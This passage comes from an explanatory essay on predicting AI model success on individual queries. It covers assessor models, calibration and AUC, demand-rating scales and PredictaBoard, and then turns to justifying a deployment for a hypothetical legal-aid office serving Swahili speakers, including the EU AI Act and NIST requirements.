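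The rate also applies only to the exact input and setup. Rewording the question, changing the system prompt or updating the model could change the rate. An agent that edits files or sends emails can alter its surroundings on the first run, as Karl's first result alters Karl, so the evaluator has to restore them before the next run. By the rule of three, 100 runs without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 3%.

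Repeated runs are most useful for test items, where the evaluator has an answer key. A predictor trained on the success rates for individual items could estimate the chance of success on a new query, but only by treating that query as similar to some test items, which again means choosing a reference class.

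## Predicting success or failure on individual tasks

An *assessor* is a separate model trained to predict whether an AI system will succeed on a given item. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, stress that an assessor makes its prediction before the system runs. This distinguishes it from a judge model, which grades a finished answer. A clinic with a good assessor could send a query its chatbot would probably get wrong straight to a doctor, so the patient would never see the wrong answer.

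To train an assessor, the evaluator collects a table of past results. Each row contains a description of one item, the system's grade on that item, and sometimes a description of the system (such as its size). Any standard prediction method can then learn to predict the grades from the descriptions. The item's description is often an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can also be a set of human-readable ratings. Either way, the choice of description determines the reference class.

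In experiments on twenty datasets, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that assessors sometimes predicted the measure of error their users cared about better when they were trained on a different measure and their forecasts were converted afterwards. For numerical predictions, the most useful substitute gave less weight to a few huge errors, which are often bad luck that no assessor could foresee.

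### Calibration, discrimination and abstaining

Forecasts are *calibrated* if they match how often the model succeeds. They *discriminate* well if the items that the model passes tend to get higher forecasts than the items it fails. To measure calibration, evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins and compute the *expected calibration error*,

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|f_b - s_b|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ items, $f_b$ is the average forecast in the bin and $s_b$ is the share of its items that the model passed. AUC measures discrimination, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

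Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly, and three invented assessors forecast its results:

| Assessor | Forecasts | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% for every query | 0 | 0.50 |
| Q | 60% for the 80 queries the model gets right, 50% for the other 20 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| R | 95% for 60 queries (57 right), 57.5% for 40 queries (23 right) | 0 | 0.78 |

Assessor P is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between queries. Assessor Q separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but its forecasts for the right ones are far too low.

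Both properties matter to a user who can *abstain*, which means leaving a query to a person instead of the model. If a wrong answer costs $L$ times as much as a referral, and $p$ is the chance that the model is right, the user should rely on the model only when

$$(1-p)\,L < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{L}.$$

With an $L$ of 10, the cutoff is 90%. Someone who applied it to Assessor P's forecasts would refer every query. The same would happen with Assessor Q's forecasts, even though the model would have answered 80 of the queries correctly. With Assessor R's, the model would answer 60 queries and make three mistakes.

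Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. A small sample of queries with known answers would show that the cutoff for Assessor Q belongs between 50% and 60%, and with that cutoff Assessor Q would be the best of the three. Rescaling cannot help Assessor P, because it gives every query the same forecast.

### Rating what each task demands

DeepSeek R1 scores 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Used alone, that score gives the same forecast for the easiest problem and the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated what each item demands to try to improve on such forecasts. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth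 rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

In a psychology puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it requires understanding other minds (perhaps level 4) but no quantitative reasoning (level 0).

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items this way, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the items and reached a consensus, which correlated with GPT-4o's ratings at 0.86 on average.

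Fifteen language models then answered the items. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues kept the items on which no other demand was rated higher, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as the demand rises. A model's ability is the demand level at which its predicted success rate is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. If someone added 500 copies of each of the hardest items, that accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike abilities from item response theory.

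These ability profiles help explain failures, since a model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably fail an item that demands 4. For their main forecasts, however, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each model directly on the 19 ratings. They compared this assessor with two that used the item's text, one based on embeddings and one fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives each assessor's average AUC, with its calibration error in brackets. More accurate models count for more in the averages.

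| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model, though they were better calibrated. They had a higher AUC on unfamiliar tasks, but the size of the lead varied greatly between models. On left-out benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.826 against the fine-tuned model's 0.740 when predicting GPT-4o's results, but only 0.710 against 0.704 for o1, the most accurate of the fifteen models. Like today's leading models, o1 reasons at length before answering, so its result is probably the better guide to them. The ratings were still clearly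 better calibrated for o1 (0.015 against 0.095). Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts mainly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version published in *Nature*, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 2025 paper has very similar figures for those two models, 0.88 and 0.87, but they are AUCs on familiar tasks. If the 88% comes from those figures, it measures how well the method ranks successes above failures, not the share of forecasts that were right. On left-out benchmarks, the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.82.

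A high AUC over many tasks may also be a poor guide to how well an assessor predicts results within one task. Suppose a model passes 90% of the items in one task and 50% in another of the same size. An assessor that forecasts 90% for every item in the first task and 50% for every item in the second has an AUC of 0.74, although it can't distinguish between items in the same task. Zhou and colleagues' main results give one AUC per model across all items, so some of the 0.84 must come from separating easy tasks from hard ones. This separation helps someone decide which tasks to give a model, but it is less useful to a clinic whose queries are all of one kind.

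### Scoring a model together with its assessor

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often fails at night. The other performs better overall but fails at random. The first is safer because its driver knows when to take over. Users therefore have reason to value predictability as well as accuracy. Predictability alone is a poor goal, though, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

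*PredictaBoard* therefore scores a model and an assessor as a pair. The user sets an *error tolerance*, the highest acceptable error rate among the queries the model answers. The benchmark then removes queries, starting with those that have the lowest forecasts of success, until the error rate among the rest falls within the tolerance. The pair's score is the share of queries that remain. With a tolerance of 10%, Assessor R would let the model in the invented example answer 60 of 100 queries, while Assessor P would let it answer none.

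Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 models with 12 simple assessors that used only the text of the question. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on the rest. Most of the 492 pairs distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well as chance, and the best had an AUC near 0.7. At an error tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could answer a good share of the questions, which is unsurprising because the best model was right 75% of the time without an assessor. The share fell sharply at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair.

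The score of 0.7 here is lower than the 0.84 for the demand ratings partly because the assessors differ. But the embedding-based assessor in Zhou and colleagues' study also reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, with an older and simpler kind of embedding than the best one in *PredictaBoard*. The models differed too, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that forecasting is much easier across 63 varied tasks than within a single benchmark.

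One assessor for GPT-4o may have relied too heavily on question length, which is a poor guide for a user whose hard questions are short. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong despite the highest forecasts of success were short, and many looked easy. Those it got right despite the lowest forecasts were very long, and many were about law or engineering. One of these, about a Detroit shop owner who carried his takings into Canada, had a forecast of 35%. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these surprises to GPT-4o and consider the forecasts reasonable.

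The pairs' scores were lower when assessors trained on MMLU-Pro had to predict results on BIG-Bench Hard. The drop exaggerates how much worse the assessors did, because a pair's score also depends on the model's accuracy, and the GPT-4o models had no BIG-Bench Hard results to include. But the assessors' own measures also worsened, especially calibration. Poor calibration doesn't lower a pair's score, because the score uses only the order of the forecasts and the cutoff is found from the test results themselves. A user has to set the cutoff beforehand, so if the forecasts are too high on the new material, the model will answer too many queries and exceed the tolerance.

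### From one task to the next in the same dataset

A user with no assessor might try a model on a few related tasks and hope that success carries over. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested whether it does on 31 datasets about subjects such as health, income and transport. A language model read one row of data, such as a person's answers to a health survey, as text and gave the probability of an outcome such as diabetes. "Zero-shot" means that the model saw no examples with known outcomes. The researchers also had the model predict other columns, hiding each in turn, for a total of 316 tasks.

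Performance varied greatly within datasets. In many of them, GPT-4o mini had an AUC above 0.9 on one column and below 0.5 on another. AUC is the chance that someone with the outcome gets a higher predicted probability than someone without it. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in the model's AUC. The AUCs for two tasks from the same dataset would therefore correlate at about 0.19, so one would explain only about 4% (0.19²) of the variance in the other.

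Some of this variation doesn't reflect the model's skill, because some columns are hard for any method to predict. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each AUC by the AUC of a conventional statistical model trained on known outcomes. The share of variance between datasets then rose to 53%, so GPT-4o mini does seem to be better at some subjects than others. A hospital that needs accurate predictions of one particular outcome still can't rely on good results for other outcomes, because the one it needs may be hard for any method to predict.

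The probabilities for individuals were poorly calibrated, with a median calibration error of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On many tasks they were consistently too high or consistently too low. For instance, a model might rank two groups correctly but give 70% to people whose real risk is 45% and 40% to people whose real risk is 15%.

These predictions can still help a user decide when to abstain, because those close to 0 or 1 were right more often than those near 0.5. The AUC for separating right predictions from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4 to almost 0.9 across tasks, and was highest on the tasks where the model predicted the outcome well. A model's confidence is therefore least informative on the tasks where users most need a warning.

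The spread of a model's probabilities also helped indicate how well it would predict on a task, even without known outcomes. When a model gave nearly everyone the same probability, it usually predicted badly. Across the 31 original tasks, the spread accounted for about 60% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o, but only 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks where the standard deviation of GPT-4o mini's probabilities was at least 0.4, its average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. Asking the models how well they expected to do was less informative, and useless for the smaller models. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread to screen out unpromising tasks, but not as a replacement for testing on known outcomes.

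### Newer models and agents

The models in these three studies date from early 2025 or before. Microsoft's article mentions GPT-5's gains on the demand scales, but its only forecasting result is the 88% for older models. Larger models may be easier to predict. In *PredictaBoard*, the assessors with the best AUCs were all for accurate models, although many accurate models had poor assessors. However, forecasts for o1 deteriorated more on new benchmarks than forecasts for GPT-4o did, which suggests the opposite.

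None of the three studies predicted how agents would perform. Zhou and colleagues' items were text questions, and few required the model to interact with anything or change its plan. An agent's task is probably harder to rate in advance, because much of the difficulty may appear only after the agent starts work. A one-sentence request to fix a bug can require a one-line repair or a redesign. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 report that people could not reliably anticipate a software-engineering agent's failures.

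### Whether forecasts only move the problem

AUC, calibration error and the share of queries within an error tolerance are all averages over test items, so an assessor can score very well on them and still give a misleading forecast for a particular query, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Model A, from the earlier example, got 96% of routine items right, 36% of atypical ones and 90% overall. An assessor that forecast a 90% chance of success for every item on that test would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecast would be far too high for every atypical query.

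An error tolerance can also hide differences in error rate between groups of queries. Suppose a pair answers 60 queries with an error rate of 5% and another 20 with an error rate of 25%. That makes 8 errors in 80 queries, which is the 10% the user was willing to accept, but each query in the second group has a one-in-four chance of a wrong answer.

A second assessor could predict when to trust the first, but the evaluator would have to validate it on averages too. More data alone won't end this regress, because no useful method can guarantee its coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Zhou and colleagues call their ability estimates "non-populational" because the estimates don't depend on other AI systems. The estimates still depend on a population of items, since an ability of 4.3 describes a model's average success on items with similar ratings.

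I think this objection is correct, but the forecasts are still useful. Suppose a clinic uses Model A for 100 queries, of which 90 are routine and 10 atypical, and a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral to a doctor. If the model answers everything, its 10 errors are as bad as 100 referrals. Referring everything also means 100 referrals, so the model's average accuracy gives the clinic no reason to prefer either policy. If an assessor can separate the two types and the clinic refers only the atypical queries, the model makes 3.6 errors on the rest. The total is then equivalent to 3.6 × 10 + 10 = 46 referrals, less than half of either alternative. The 96% and 36% are still averages, but they help the clinic because the two groups need different decisions.

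More generally, if each forecast $p$ equals the true success rate in its group, the mean squared error of the forecasts is

$$\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p}) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the overall success rate. Splitting a group into smaller ones can only increase the variance of $p$ or leave it the same, so it never makes the forecasts worse on average. For Model A, separating routine from atypical queries lowers the error from 0.09 to about 0.058.

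That result assumes the evaluator knows each group's true success rate, but estimates from small groups are noisy. How much the noise matters depends on the decision. An estimate of 36% from 50 items could easily be off by 14 points, but the true rate would still be far below the clinic's 90% cutoff. If the model got 18 of 20 items right in another group, the 95% interval would run from roughly 70% to 97%, so the clinic wouldn't know whether to refer those queries.

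A clinic can stop splitting queries into smaller groups when no further split would move a group across its cutoff. But it can't check every possible split. The model succeeds on 96% of routine queries, yet it could still fail on every query in a group that makes up 3% of them.

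## Justifying reliance on an evaluation in a particular deployment

Nobody can check every group, so a deployer has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a particular use. For example, a hypothetical legal-aid office in a European city gives free advice on housing and benefits. About 5% of its clients write in Swahili, and its interpreter comes in only one day a week. A developer offers the office an AI assistant that scored 88% on an English multiple-choice test of legal knowledge. The office wants to know whether the assistant can advise its Swahili speakers.

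### Stating the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a construct or a *criterion*, which is something people can measure directly. "The assistant understands the law" is about a construct. To support it, the office would need evidence that different tests of legal understanding give consistent results and that they measure something other than memory or reading. "Swahili speakers who use the assistant take the right next step in their case" is about a criterion, because a lawyer can look at what each client did.

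The claim about clients is the one the office cares about, and it is also easier to check. Checking it mainly requires *criterion validity*, evidence that the score predicts the outcome. If a test reliably predicted which assistants helped clients, the office could use it without settling whether any of the assistants understands the law.

Salaudeen and colleagues also require *content validity* (the test covers the relevant material) and *external validity* (the results hold in the setting where people will use the system) for every claim. *Consequential validity* concerns whether acting on the score has the effects people wanted. To get from the 88% to its own claim, the office has to defend several steps:

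| Claim about the assistant | Validity at stake | Where the argument can break | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers questions about local housing and benefits law correctly | Content | The benchmark may cover other countries or repealed laws | Lawyers grade its replies to past questions |
| It does so in Swahili | External | The benchmark is in English | Give it the same messages in both languages |
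| It advises individual clients correctly | External | Exam questions contain every relevant fact, and clients' messages often don't | Grade whole conversations |
| Its clients take the right next step | Criterion | The benchmark grades only the assistant | Check what clients filed, and when |
| Its clients do better than they do now | Consequential | The benchmark includes no comparison with the interpreter | Compare outcomes with the current service |

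Legal advice is especially likely to fail when general law is applied to one client. Mukundan and colleagues point out that even an accurate account of a rule doesn't establish that a particular person is eligible for a benefit. Eligibility also depends on the jurisdiction, the current law and facts the assistant may never have asked about. They cite a 2024 study in which language models invented legal information and accepted false premises in users' questions.

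### What a local test can find

Suppose the office takes 100 past messages from Swahili speakers and has its interpreter translate them into English. It gives the assistant both versions, and lawyers grade the replies. The assistant answers 78 messages correctly in both languages, 14 only in English, 4 only in Swahili and 4 in neither. It scores 92% in English and 82% in Swahili.

The 95% interval for that 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the office can't tell from 100 messages whether the loss is trivial or serious. Some loss is unsurprising, since Dhar and colleagues found that many test questions differed in difficulty between Swahili and English.

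The test is more useful for deciding what to do next. The assistant failed on 18 messages in Swahili but succeeded on 14 of them when a human interpreter translated them into English, so translating messages first might fix most of the failures. However, the interpreter is away four days a week, and on those days the office would need machine translation, which requires its own test.

Grading 200 replies at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours of lawyers' time, and the office still wouldn't know what clients do with the advice. Given the 61-point gap in the medical trial, it would be unwise to assume they follow it. The office would have to look at what some of them filed.

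### Three proposals for sharing the work

A small office can't do all of this alone. Three proposals from 2026 divide the work differently:

| Proposal | What it requires | Who does the work | What the office still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards with staged evaluation | A statement of each benchmark's assumptions, then tests of those that may fail locally | Benchmark designers write the card, and the deployer runs the tests | How the assistant does with its own clients |
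| Item-level release | Every question, prompt, reply and grade, in a common format | Evaluators publish the data, and a shared archive maintains it | How the assistant does in Swahili, if the benchmark has no Swahili items |
| Validity Case | An argument for each claim behind a decision, with limits on use and remedies | The provider, the deployer and an assessor | How much evidence is enough |

With Raman and colleagues' *BenchmarkCards*, a benchmark's designers answer factual questions about it once, such as who wrote the items and whether the test uses single messages or conversations. Each deployer then marks which of those conditions hold in its own setting. In the card for the medical trial, four of the five assumptions failed and the other held only partly. The example questions don't cover language or country, the two topics the legal-aid office most needs, so it would have to add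 them.

In *staged evaluation*, the deployer tests the assumptions that fail, starting with those it can check from messages and conversations alone. It fixes any large drops in performance before testing what people do with the answers, which may require a behavioural study or a randomised trial. The deployer can sometimes change the service to make an assumption true. For example, a caseworker at the office could phone every client before a deadline, so that less depends on whether clients act on a written reply.

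Raman and colleagues answer worries about cost by saying the tests on messages and conversations need only a few local samples, which is too optimistic. Twenty messages would easily reveal a collapse as large as the one in the medical trial. But with that many, a standard test at the 5% level would more often than not miss a fall in accuracy from 95% to 83%, the drop Raman and colleagues found when patients wrote the queries. An office that found no significant difference might wrongly conclude that the assumption held. It should instead check how large a gap is consistent with its data.

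*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks evaluators to publish the data they usually discard after computing an average, namely the items, the exact prompts and settings, the model's replies and the grade for each reply. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

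Their analysis of an old benchmark, a bAbI task meant to test basic deduction, shows a pattern that an average score can hide. An item might say that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped items by which models tended to pass them, items with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models' scores therefore depended partly on a tendency to name particular animals.

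The legal-aid office could use data like this to pick out the questions about housing and read the assistant's replies before spending its own money. The evaluator has already generated the replies, so the extra work is mostly converting, checking and uploading them. But even detailed data from an English exam won't show how the assistant handles a tenant's message in Swahili.

The *Validity Case* of Mukundan and colleagues goes furthest, because it specifies what should happen when the evidence falls short. The institution must say what claim supports its decision, why the evidence applies to these people, what could undermine the claim and who answers a challenge. The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do, and the deployer has to justify using it locally. An assessor, who should be independent when the stakes are high, then reaches one of four findings:

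- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution must get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may go ahead with that use only, and must monitor it.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

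The office's test might provide enough evidence to use the assistant for drafting replies that a lawyer checks, but not for giving unsupervised advice. If parliament later changed the eviction rules and the assistant kept citing the old ones, the office would have to suspend it and contact the clients it had misadvised. Neither BenchmarkCards nor item-level release includes such a duty.

The limit on use also has to work in practice. A lawyer who can't read Swahili can't check a draft in Swahili, so the assistant would have to draft in English and translate the reply after the lawyer approved it.

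Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated BenchmarkCards, and Mukundan and colleagues say their proposal also needs empirical evaluation. A deployer could fill in either document carefully and still rely on bad evidence.

### What the EU's AI Act and NIST require

The AI Act contains many of these ideas, but its rules on validity may not cover the legal-aid office. They apply to *high-risk* systems, and Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this list is exhaustive and that classification depends on the purpose the provider intends.

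An assistant that only explains the law to clients is probably not on the high-risk list. A system that assesses who is eligible for essential public benefits normally would be, even if a private organisation ran it for a public authority. According to the draft, requiring a person to be involved does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

For high-risk systems, *Article 9* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended EU AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Under *Article 10*, test data must take account of the people and the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting for which the system is intended, as far as its purpose requires. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. *Article 13* requires instructions that give the tested level of accuracy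 and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups.

These are sensible requirements for per-case validity at the level of a deployment or a subgroup. Their weakness is that they depend heavily on how the provider describes the system's purpose. A provider that describes its tool as being for English and French speakers may have no duty to test it in Swahili. The Act also doesn't specify how accurate a system must be. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

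The duties also do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The amendment's recitals give late technical standards as one reason the rules had become harder to comply with than expected (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

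The same amendment makes local testing for bias easier. Until now, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to look for bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The office could therefore have a legal basis for using such data to check whether the assistant's replies are worse for clients of a particular ethnic origin, if it had no other way to find out.

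NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary in the United States. According to Mukundan and colleagues, it calls for organisations to demonstrate validity and reliability before deployment. The accompanying playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, and recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. NIST's 2026 report on evaluation statistics covers only a benchmark's own items and the wider universe of similar items, and messages from Swahili-speaking tenants may belong to neither group.

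### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Demanding strong evidence for every use could keep helpful systems from people who have few alternatives. Suppose the interpreter correctly answers 60 of every 100 Swahili messages in time, and the other 40 clients get no answer by their deadline. If leaving a client without an answer does 1 unit of harm and a wrong answer does 2, the current service does 40 units of harm per 100 messages.

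If the assistant answered all 100 messages in Swahili at 82% accuracy, its 18 errors would do 36 units of harm. The 95% interval for that accuracy is about 73% to 88%, which corresponds to 23 to 53 units of harm, so we can't tell from the test whether replacing the interpreter would help.

If the assistant answered only the 40 messages that the interpreter can't reach, it would make about 7 errors and do 14 units of harm, with a range of 9 to 21. The whole range is well below 40, so the office can justify this narrower use with the evidence it already has. Mukundan and colleagues similarly recommend that, when several possibilities remain credible, the assessor ask whether the same action would be justified under each.

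That conclusion depends on the assumed harms. If a wrong answer were six times as bad as no answer, perhaps because it stopped clients from seeking help elsewhere, even the narrower use would do slightly more harm than leaving the messages unanswered. The conclusion also depends on the assistant doing as well on those 40 messages as on the test messages.

Salaudeen and colleagues would likewise require stronger evidence as the potential harm grows. They want strict conditions and independent replication for a claim about medical triage, but would accept much lighter evidence for one about puzzle games. They also advise deployers to decide beforehand how much risk they will accept, and to publish their reasons. The office might let the assistant explain which form to use after a short test, since a wrong form usually means only a second visit, but require stronger evidence before letting it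 state eviction deadlines, since a client given the wrong deadline could lose their home.

This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, but the stakes can be highest for groups with the least data. By the rule of three, the office would need about 300 replies without a wrong deadline to show that the error rate is below 1%. If it gets 4,000 messages a year, only 200 are from Swahili speakers, and not all of those involve deadlines. The office can't meet that standard by testing alone, so a lawyer should check every reply that mentions a deadline.

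Ten offices that serve similar clients under the same law could collect 300 such messages by contributing 30 each. But publishing the messages would endanger clients' privacy, and developers might train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness also helps developers remove known test items from training data, though this works only if they choose to remove them. It also accepts private test sets, access for verified users and delayed release. A private shared set would be safest for the offices, and they could reuse it whenever the developer updated the assistant.
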